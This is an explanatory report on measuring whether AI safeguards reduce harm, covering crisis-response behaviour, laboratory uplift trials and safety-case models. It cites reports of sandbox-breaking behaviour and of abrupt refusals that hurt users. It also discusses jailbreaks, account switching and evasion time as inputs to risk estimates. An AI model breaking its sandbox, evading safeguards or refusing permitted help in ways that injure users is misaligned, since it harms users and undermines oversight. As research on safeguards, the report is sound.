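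Anthropic kept strong safeguards in both areas and announced more places in its verified access programmes for professionals, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that early testing showed a 55% drop in blocked requests with Fable 5.2. Anthropic considers the new model's protection no weaker than its predecessor's. The 55% cannot be combined with the earlier 60% to give an 82% fall in blocks, because the 60% measures interventions per session in Claude Code and the 55% measures requests in a test.

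### What outsiders still don't know

Anthropic has published a good deal about how often its safeguards act and much less about what happened as a result.

| | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Under 5% of sessions at launch, and percentage reductions since | The share of blocks that were mistakes |
| Attacks | Results of tests, and a statement that monitoring found misuse | How many attacks the safeguards prevented |
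| Defensive work | Complaints and a benchmark gap | How many flaws stayed open because of a block or the withdrawal |
| Users | Protests and the open letter | How many people left, and what they used instead |

Anthropic's own monitoring provides the clearest sign that some misuse got past the company's other checks. It uses a method called self-assessment, in which the model answers a short question about the safety of each conversation just after it responds. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that since June this method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Because the stronger classifier is the standard of comparison, these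 figures don't count misuse that both methods missed.

Anthropic could fill some of the gaps in the table from its own records. Reviewers could read a random sample of blocked requests and estimate how many were legitimate. Some requests might come from either a tester or a thief, and to classify those, reviewers would have to know who the user was. The share of blocked users who switched to another tool, which the displacement formula requires, would be harder to find. Woodward warned about the withdrawal that after an outright ban "people will find other ways around it," and his warning also applies to users whose requests are blocked.

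## Do chatbots' crisis responses help the people who receive them?

The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were mainly meant to stop users from harming other people, so a safeguard has worked if a hacker gives up and leaves. But when someone tells a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide, the user is the person at risk, and they may have nobody else to talk to if they leave.

### What developers do

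The simplest intervention is a referral, in which the chatbot urges the user to contact a crisis line, a doctor or someone they trust. Developers also train models to reply more safely. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI teach ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards care, according to the company's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Like safe-completion training, this work addresses what a reply contains as well as whether the model refuses.

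Another intervention is to route the conversation to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On Fable 5, by contrast, blocked requests go to a weaker model.

Some interventions bring in another person. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about dangerous conversations. Since May 2026, users have also been able to name a trusted contact, but NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that someone already in crisis may struggle to do so. Developers can also restrict what young people may use, or keep them off the service.

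### How OpenAI measures its replies

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculated from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with the chatbot.

OpenAI reported three results for its replies to these users after an update to GPT-5.

| Measure | Compared with | Result |
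|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 91% of replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from real conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 65% fewer replies that fell short of the standard |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* notes that these tests, like OpenAI's other safety tests, were deliberately harder than average use, so the 9% rate does not mean that 9% of a million people get a bad reply each week. The estimate from real conversations is more relevant, but it gives only the relative change. A 65% fall could mean that bad replies went from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

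OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can fail in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is. The company later tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI reports that users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. This comparison is a useful check for side effects, but it doesn't measure whether the summaries help people in crisis.

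A figure from October 2026 comes closer to measuring an outcome because it covers what users did. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that in nearly half of the teenage conversations in which ChatGPT suggested a break, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. But many of those conversations would have ended soon anyway. To find the reminder's effect, OpenAI would need to withhold it from a random group and compare how long each group continued. Even that comparison would not show whether shorter conversations make teenagers healthier.

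### From a good reply to a safer person

A clinician who rates a reply judges whether it follows good practice, but a referral helps only if the user acts on it, gets through to someone and receives help that works.

Many people stop at the first of these steps. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,800 people a month complete an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. About 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

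Others speak to a helpline but don't get the care it refers them to. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of suicide prevention services, describes interviews with 376 people who had called an American crisis line. Only 44% of the suicidal and crisis callers referred to mental health care used it. The obstacles included cost and callers' own attitudes to treatment. So even if a chatbot referred every user in danger to help, it could change what only a few of them do.

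The ratings are also uncertain. OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

A reply that looks caring may also be wrong for a particular person. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress, a therapist guides the patient through a traumatic memory, and some distress is part of the treatment. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored at least 0.91 for acknowledging the patient's feelings, but in the most severe scenarios three of them scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for whether the reply suited the treatment. They calmed patients who were supposed to stay with the memory, offered false reassurance or inserted crisis-line details during an exercise.

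AI judges produced these scores, and no patients took part, so the study does not show that anyone got worse. Most people who mention suicide to a general chatbot are not doing a therapy exercise, and a developer that cannot check whether a therapist is supervising has good reason to accept some needless interruptions. But the study shows how a model could score better on a measure of crisis referrals while becoming less useful for treatment.

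### What happens after the user says no

People in crisis often turn down the first offer of help. To find out what chatbots do next, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots. The users were simulated, and each conversation had three stages:

1. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Every chatbot responded by recommending outside help.
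2. The user declined. If the chatbot recommended help again, the user declined again, up to ten times.
3. The user asked to change the subject and sent a series of messages about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

In the first stage, all 17 chatbots made a referral in every conversation, and 99.7% of the time it came in the first reply. A safety test that stopped there would give them all nearly full marks. It would also match California law, which since January 2026 has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts but does not specify what to do if the user declines.

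After the first refusal, the chatbots differed widely in how often they kept recommending help. Claude Opus 5.5 did so after an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash after an average of 9.94. The table shows five of the 17 chatbots. The first two columns of figures are shares of conversations, and the last two are shares of replies.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the change of subject | Asked about safety during the refusals | Asked about safety after the change of subject |
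|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76.0% | 100% | 22.7% |

Across all 17 chatbots, how persistently a chatbot repeated its referral in the second stage was unrelated to how often it asked about the user's safety in the third (correlation −0.04). Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral almost every time but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. GPT-5.6 Luna usually did both. Claude Opus 5.5 was the least persistent, but it asked about safety in every reply during the refusals and usually returned to the referral later.

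Nobody knows which of these approaches is best for the user, and Nepal and colleagues point out that their effect on help-seeking is untested. They still think it is hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal. More worryingly, they found that chatbots that stopped referring users to help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). When the simulated user declined help, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That reply could comfort someone enough to keep them talking, but it could also make turning to another person seem unnecessary.

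Suicide prevention courses for the public teach people to ask what is stopping someone from getting help and then to work on that obstacle. Only 2% of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek help asked about obstacles.

In all five pairs, the newer chatbot persisted less than the older one. Average persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. The study cannot show whether this change was deliberate or whether it made users less safe. The chatbots did show some sign of good judgement, returning to the referral in 68% of conversations in which the user had stated an intention to act, compared with 40% of those in which the user had expressed only a passive wish to be dead.

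The scripted user had no age or history and declined in the same words every time. A real person might explain their refusal or change their mind. The researchers also tested the models through a programming interface, without the instructions, routing and alerts that a consumer app may add. Their results therefore describe how the models behave by default, and the deployed products may do better or worse.

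### Can a refusal itself do harm?

Some chatbots respond to a crisis by stopping the conversation. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that this can injure the person it is meant to protect, and call the result "abrupt refusal secondary harm". In their account, people confide in a chatbot and come to feel safe with it. When a triggered safeguard suddenly replaces the warm tone with a scripted message, users experience this as rejection, much as a patient might if a therapist ended treatment without warning. They may feel ashamed or become less willing to seek help from anyone.

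In one proposed crisis response, the chatbot acknowledges the user's feelings, explains its limits without blame, offers a choice of safe next steps and helps plan the one the user picks.

Ni and Yang base their argument mostly on counselling theory. They add users' descriptions of chatbots, including one anonymous social media post by someone whose conversation had been interrupted by a safety warning. They present their paper as a framework for future research and do not claim to have shown how often the harm occurs. They accept that a chatbot is not a therapist, so what is known about abandoned patients may not apply.

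Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond the Single Turn*. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the users had encountered a refusal. Refusals included redirections to another topic as well as flat statements that the chatbot could not help.

The interviews support the claim that refusals can hurt. One user felt shame, and another became angry and sad, as though losing a friend. When a third mentioned that alcohol now made him more tired than when he was young, the chatbot told him it could not give medical advice, which he found infantilising.

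The evidence that refusals do lasting damage is much weaker. The user who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened earlier. Survey participants rated descriptions of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), and the average was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. The descriptions came from news stories and Reddit posts, most of them about bad experiences, so the near-neutral averages suggest that participants saw some value even in refusals that had gone badly.

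But these are opinions about other people's conversations, and only six users gave interviews. People who had stopped using chatbots because of a refusal were unlikely to take part. Tang and colleagues did not compare people who received a refusal with similar people who did not, so their study cannot show whether refusals change the risk of self-harm.

It is also unclear whether gentler refusals are better. One interviewee preferred blunt ones because she could tell she had triggered a safeguard. She found soft redirections harder to recognise and felt they made the chatbot's ordinary voice less trustworthy. Referrals can carry risks as well: she avoided the American crisis line because she feared for her privacy and worried that a call might bring the police to someone's door.

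### Alerts and age limits for teenagers

An age limit turns people away before they have asked for anything. OpenAI restricts teenagers' use instead of excluding them. Its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version with stronger protections. The company automatically places users in this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), also from OpenAI, argues that keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood would leave them unprepared for a technology that will shape their lives. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure is a good reason to consider what teenagers would lose under a ban, but it is little evidence about the minority who use the chatbot when they are in distress.

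The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that the new version failed to refer users to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should. Parents received no alerts about explicit discussions of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company can offer them a safe version.

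OpenAI replied that alerts may take hours to become active after a parent and teenager link their accounts, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. According to Geo News, Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Both could be partly right, but in either case a worried parent who has just linked accounts may wrongly think the alerts are already working.

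The institute also found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the tester claimed to be 13. The institute gets some of its funding from industry, including from companies whose products it tests, but says it controls its own findings.

An alert to parents can help only if several steps succeed. As an invented example, suppose the system recognises 80% of the teenagers in danger as under 18, 25% of those have a linked parent, and an alert arrives in time in 75% of those cases. Parents would then hear in time about 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 15% of the teenagers in danger. The real figure is unknown because, as Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* pointed out, OpenAI had not disclosed how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took or how often they failed.

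Even a perfect alert to a parent might not protect a teenager. The parent might respond well, or might frighten the teenager into hiding the problem. A teenager blocked by an age limit might talk to a friend, move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards or tell nobody. The limit's effect depends on how many teenagers do each of these, which a count of blocked accounts doesn't show.

### Has anyone followed the users?

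Nobody appears to have published a trial, survey or study of health records that follows people after a chatbot's crisis response, or after an age restriction, to see how they fared.

The closest trials test chatbots as treatment. Suhas BN and colleagues cite a 210-person trial of a chatbot called Therabot, in which symptoms of depression and anxiety fell. They also cite a review of 18 chatbot trials with 3,477 participants, which found small improvements that had disappeared three months later. These trials measure how people feel, which ratings of replies don't. But they test a whole programme of conversations, so they can't isolate the effect of a crisis referral.

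Researchers have tested crisis referrals elsewhere online. A study on the mental health app Koko evaluated a short automated message designed to overcome people's reasons for not using crisis services. According to the protocol for *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, that study inspired the Dutch helpline's randomised trial, which tested whether a similar message would lead people with severe suicidal thoughts to contact the helpline. A chatbot company could run a similar trial by giving every user a referral, randomly choosing between two forms of it, and later asking users, with their consent, whether they had sought help.

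Without such studies, much of the public evidence comes from individual deaths. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Health records alone would be incomplete in a case like hers, because her therapist could not have recorded thoughts she never mentioned. The chat log shows what she disclosed and how ChatGPT replied, but not whether a different reply would have saved her.

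Lawsuits have the same limitation. They begin with a death or an injury, so the court never learns about the people who received a similar reply and went on to get help. One suit followed the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. A court can, however, obtain a complete conversation that a company would otherwise keep private, which may reveal exactly how a safeguard failed.

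## Can a safeguard's effect on harm be estimated before release?

Lawsuits come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. Before release, the developer has only test results and needs a way to estimate harm from them. Researchers have tried to calculate the harm from tests and expert estimates, and have run trials in which people attempt a task with and without AI.

### How much time does a safeguard cost a misuser?

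*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures a safeguard by how much time people must spend getting around it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. The paper's safety case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a set of requests that someone trying to misuse the system would need to make. Paid testers then try to get the system to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each tester gets and how long it takes. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long getting a new account takes.

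The developer puts the results into an "uplift model", a calculation with three steps:

1. **Estimate the harm with no AI system.** Experts estimate how many people try each year, how long they will keep trying, how their chance of success grows with time and how much damage each success does.
2. **Estimate the harm with the AI system.** The developer estimates how much faster people would work with an unguarded version, then adds the time they would lose to the safeguards.
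3. **Subtract the harm with no AI from the harm with the guarded system.** The difference is the harm that the release adds.

In each case,

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of how long people keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success among everyone who tries.

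Only *p*(*t*) changes from one case to another. Suppose someone could make a certain amount of progress in *w* weeks with the unguarded system, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes *E* more weeks. With the safeguards on, the same progress takes *w* + *E* weeks, and some people give up before then.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a crime. Sixty of them give up after 5 weeks, 30 after 10 weeks and 10 after 30 weeks. Without AI, each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's chance of success. With an unguarded AI system, each week adds a full point. (All these numbers are invented.)

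With no AI, the expected number of successes is 60 × 0.5% + 30 × 1% + 10 × 3% = 0.9 a year. With the unguarded system it is ten times as high, 9 a year.

Now suppose the testers find that getting a week's worth of useful answers takes four more weeks of evading safeguards. Someone who works for 5 weeks gets one useful week, so the three groups get 1, 2 and 6 useful weeks. The expected number of successes is 60 × 1% + 30 × 2% + 10 × 6% = 1.8. The release therefore adds 0.9 successes a year, or $9 million of harm if each success does $10 million of damage. The safeguards prevent 7.2 successes compared with releasing the system unguarded.

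The table shows what happens if only the evasion time changes.

| Weeks of evasion per useful week | Successes per year | Prevented by the safeguards | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |

If the true evasion time is three weeks instead of four, the estimate of prevented harm falls by only 6%, but the harm added by the release rises by 50%. A developer that allows at most one extra success a year would release the system if evasion takes four weeks but not if it takes three. A developer can therefore be fairly sure that a safeguard helps but unsure whether the product is safe enough to release.

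The pattern of evasion matters as well as the total time. Suppose a jailbreak takes eight weeks to find but then unlocks everything. The 60 least patient people give up before finding it, but the 10 most patient get 22 useful weeks each. The formula now gives 2.8 successes, so the release adds 1.9.

Even that is slightly too low, because Clymer and colleagues assume that people keep making the same requests however long evasion takes. The 60 impatient people would do better to work without the AI system, which would bring the total to 3.1. If someone posted the jailbreak online, everyone could use it at once and the total would return to 9.

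The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although an AI system might lead more people to try. The starting level of harm should include harm done with help from other AI tools, since people can switch to them.

Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after release. In their simulation of a deployed system, which used example values, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to do the harmful work. A developer that could respond within a month would be in time to prevent this. The argument does not work for harms that take only a few days or a few requests. Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think it is generally more useful than no model.

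### Does AI help novices in a laboratory?

One of the most uncertain inputs to such an estimate is how much an AI system without safeguards helps. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using safe stand-ins for dangerous materials.

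The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it along with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. Participants received no instructions for the experiments and had to work out which materials to request. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

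| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. People with AI tended to get further, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

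The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the main outcome, the 95% confidence interval runs from the AI group succeeding at about a quarter of the internet group's rate to succeeding at 2.6 times that rate. A doubling is therefore quite possible, though a fivefold improvement is unlikely.

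The models' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so it measured how much the models could help, not how much harm safeguards could prevent. But safeguards can remove only help that a model would have given. If mid-2025 models gave novices little practical help in a laboratory, blocking that help would have prevented little harm of this kind. This may not be true of later models, which are far more capable.

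AI made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The models' ordinary safeguards were on, but 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

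The researchers' conclusion that such safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use goes further than the evidence. The 89.6% comes from an analysis of participants' written responses, and someone who didn't mention a refusal may still have had one. The study also had no group using the same models without safeguards, so it can't show how much more such a group would have achieved.

### Testing the safeguard itself

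Comparing AI with no AI measures the effect of the AI system. To measure the effect of a safeguard, a trial needs one group that has the safeguard and another that uses the same AI system without it. These results are invented:

| What participants can use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% |
| Internet and AI without safeguards | 30% |
| Internet and AI with safeguards | 14% |

The AI system adds 20 percentage points without safeguards and 4 with them, so the safeguards remove 16. A trial that left out the group using the system without safeguards would measure only the 4 points, and nobody could tell whether the safeguards were strong or the system was weak.

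*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every study of harmful uplift test people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. The AI-only condition shows whether the person contributes anything or just passes on the model's answer. But none of the three conditions varies the safeguards, so a study of safeguards needs at least one more group.

A pre-release trial of a safeguard with volunteers would be hard to run well. Volunteers who stop when the system refuses would make the safeguard look better than it is, so the researchers would have to pay people to get around it, as Clymer and colleagues propose. The tasks also have to be harmless, but a safeguard against dangerous biology may not react to harmless biology. Developers could set the safeguard to treat a harmless subject as forbidden, but they would then have to assume that it works about as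 well on the real danger.

### How large and how strict should a trial be?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines, many of them borrowed from medicine and psychology. Under these guidelines, researchers should register their plans in advance, keep the model version fixed, check whether the control group secretly uses AI, and limit their conclusions to the people, tasks and system they tested. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

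Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Participants got new models, including GPT-5, as companies released them, which is realistic but makes it harder to say which models the result applies to.

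Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10% would take about 700 people per group by the standard formula, roughly nine times as many as Hong and colleagues had. An eight-week laboratory trial of that size would be expensive, so researchers may have to use easier tasks or measure partial progress.

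The two sets of advice differ on how strong the evidence must be. The guidelines recommend *p* < 0.005 for claiming a new effect, to avoid false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues use the ordinary 0.05, because they think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. Both thresholds can be right in a trial of safeguards, depending on the question. If researchers are testing whether an unguarded model is dangerous, missing a real effect is the worse mistake, so 0.05 is reasonable. The stricter threshold makes more sense for testing whether a safeguard works, because the worse mistake there is to see an effect that doesn't exist.

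A result of "no significant difference" is also not enough to call a model safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide the largest acceptable effect in advance and then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Hong and colleagues' main result would rule out a fivefold increase in success but not a twofold one.

The main measure Vaccaro and colleagues propose is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. This ratio is easy to understand but a poor guide to harm. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5, but among 1,000 people the first means 4 more successes and the second means 400. To estimate harm, a developer needs the difference between the rates as well as the ratio.

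### Reporting tests with and without safeguards

Developers can compare guarded and unguarded systems more easily by running the same tests on both. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely did this. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of their proposal, OpenAI had reported results with and without safeguards for its o1 model, Anthropic only results for versions that rarely refuse, and Google only results with safeguards on.

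The summary illustrates the proposal with four models. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests.

| Model | Correct answers | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
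| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A jailbreak or theft of o1 would probably do more damage than one of Gemini 1.5 Pro because o1 has more knowledge, although the two models look about equally safe on the dangerous requests alone. More of o1's safety depends on its safeguards, which is a reason to test them harder.

A developer that reports both results should say which safeguards it switched off. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers but with the refusal training, so the tests do not show what a fully unguarded Astra would do. The two tests should also use the same prompts.

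### Field tests with ordinary users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has piloted a method that includes ordinary users. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot. The applications were meant to plan meals, plan trips or discuss television series without giving away the plot. The plot details stood in for private or dangerous information, so testers could try to extract forbidden content without doing harm.

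NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, people trying to make them break the rules, and people using them normally. An application broke the rules if it gave out forbidden information or withheld permitted information. NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 (highest risk).

| Application | Fixed prompts | People trying to break it | Ordinary use |
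|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, but the order of the scores within each row is informative. The trip planner got its lowest score on the fixed prompts, and the meal planner got its highest on them, so the fixed prompts did not consistently overstate or understate the risk in ordinary use. The comparison is rough because each task had only three to eight fixed prompts and the scores for the other two tests also include people's opinions.

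The television guide scored poorly in ordinary use because users rated its answers low for helpfulness and completeness, although they reported no spoilers. An overcautious safeguard could produce this pattern, but so could an application that isn't very good.

The pilot did not measure harm directly, because NIST asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, not whether they cooked it or had an allergic reaction. It also did not compare each application with a version that had no safeguards. A developer could record these outcomes and make this comparison in a small field test before release, at least where the possible harm is mild.

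### Are the numbers too precise to trust?

Trials take months and new AI models appear faster, so some researchers estimate harm from benchmark scores, which are much quicker to get. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks. Human experts and AI-simulated experts estimated how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

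Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, make a similar calculation and then multiply the result by a number that reflects the conditions of release, such as whether the public or only vetted users have access. This multiplier is the part of the calculation that accounts for restrictions on use, and they say it has the weakest evidence. Their values for cyberattacks are illustrative guesses, and they think the evidence for biology is too thin to set any numerical limit.

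The other inputs are uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 1% rise in cybercrime could therefore add between $1 billion and $10 billion in damage a year. Giving the result as a single figure makes it look far more certain than it is, and a developer keen to release a model could choose inputs that keep the figure under its limit.

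*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that predictions using words such as "significantly" are much harder to prove wrong than numerical ones, so people learn less from them. For example, somebody can check a developer's claim that evading a safeguard takes four weeks.

Before the results of the novice biology trial were known, 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, about five times the actual 5.2%. The virologists' median was 40%. The size of the error would have been much harder to see if the forecasters had predicted only that AI would "help considerably".

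Experts have also underestimated how well AI would do on a test. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. Many forecasters in the later study made the opposite error, overestimating how much AI would help people in a laboratory.

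The reply works only for numbers that people can check. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% with protection against jailbreaks, a ban on open-weight releases of the most advanced models, and screening of DNA orders. This is one of the few published estimates of how much safeguards would reduce a catastrophic harm. However, it covers several measures together, and such epidemics are too rare for anyone to check it soon.

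A developer can make its estimate more useful by publishing a range and identifying the assumption most likely to change its decision. In the worked example, that assumption is the evasion time, which is also the easiest to check after release. If the testers needed weeks to find a jailbreak and someone else posts one online after three days, the estimate was wrong.

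## How can a change in harm be traced to a safeguard after release?

Once a product is in use, a developer can replace some of its estimates with counts. If harm falls after a new safeguard arrives, though, the count alone does not show why, because it leaves out the counterfactual. The quantity to estimate is

effect = harm with the safeguard − harm without it,

for the same people over the same period. A negative effect means the safeguard prevented harm. Nobody can observe both terms, because at any given time a person either has the safeguard or doesn't. Every method therefore fills in the missing term with other people or another period, and goes wrong if those differ in some further way.

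Suppose a chatbot sometimes gives wrong doses for medicines, and its developer adds a check that blocks doubtful answers. The harm is the number of users who take an overdose after following an answer. There are four common ways to estimate the check's effect. (The overdose figures below are invented.)

### Randomised rollout

The developer turns the check on for a random half of its users. Suppose each half has 10 million people, and 40 overdose with the check and 60 without it. The check then prevents two overdoses per million users. Because the split is random, the halves should otherwise be alike. If the developer also releases a new model that month, both halves get it and the comparison still works.

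This design assumes that the group one person is assigned to does not affect what happens to anyone else. Safeguards against misuse can easily break that assumption. If half of all accounts lack a safeguard, an attacker who opens three accounts has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one without it. When blocked attackers switch accounts, the protected half looks much safer although total harm has not changed. Attackers also adapt, so a two-week trial may overstate the effect of a safeguard that takes them a month to get around.

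Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend randomising whole groups, such as schools or hospitals, when researchers can't confine an algorithm to individuals. This limits contact between the two arms of the trial, but it usually takes many more people than randomising individuals to reach the same precision.

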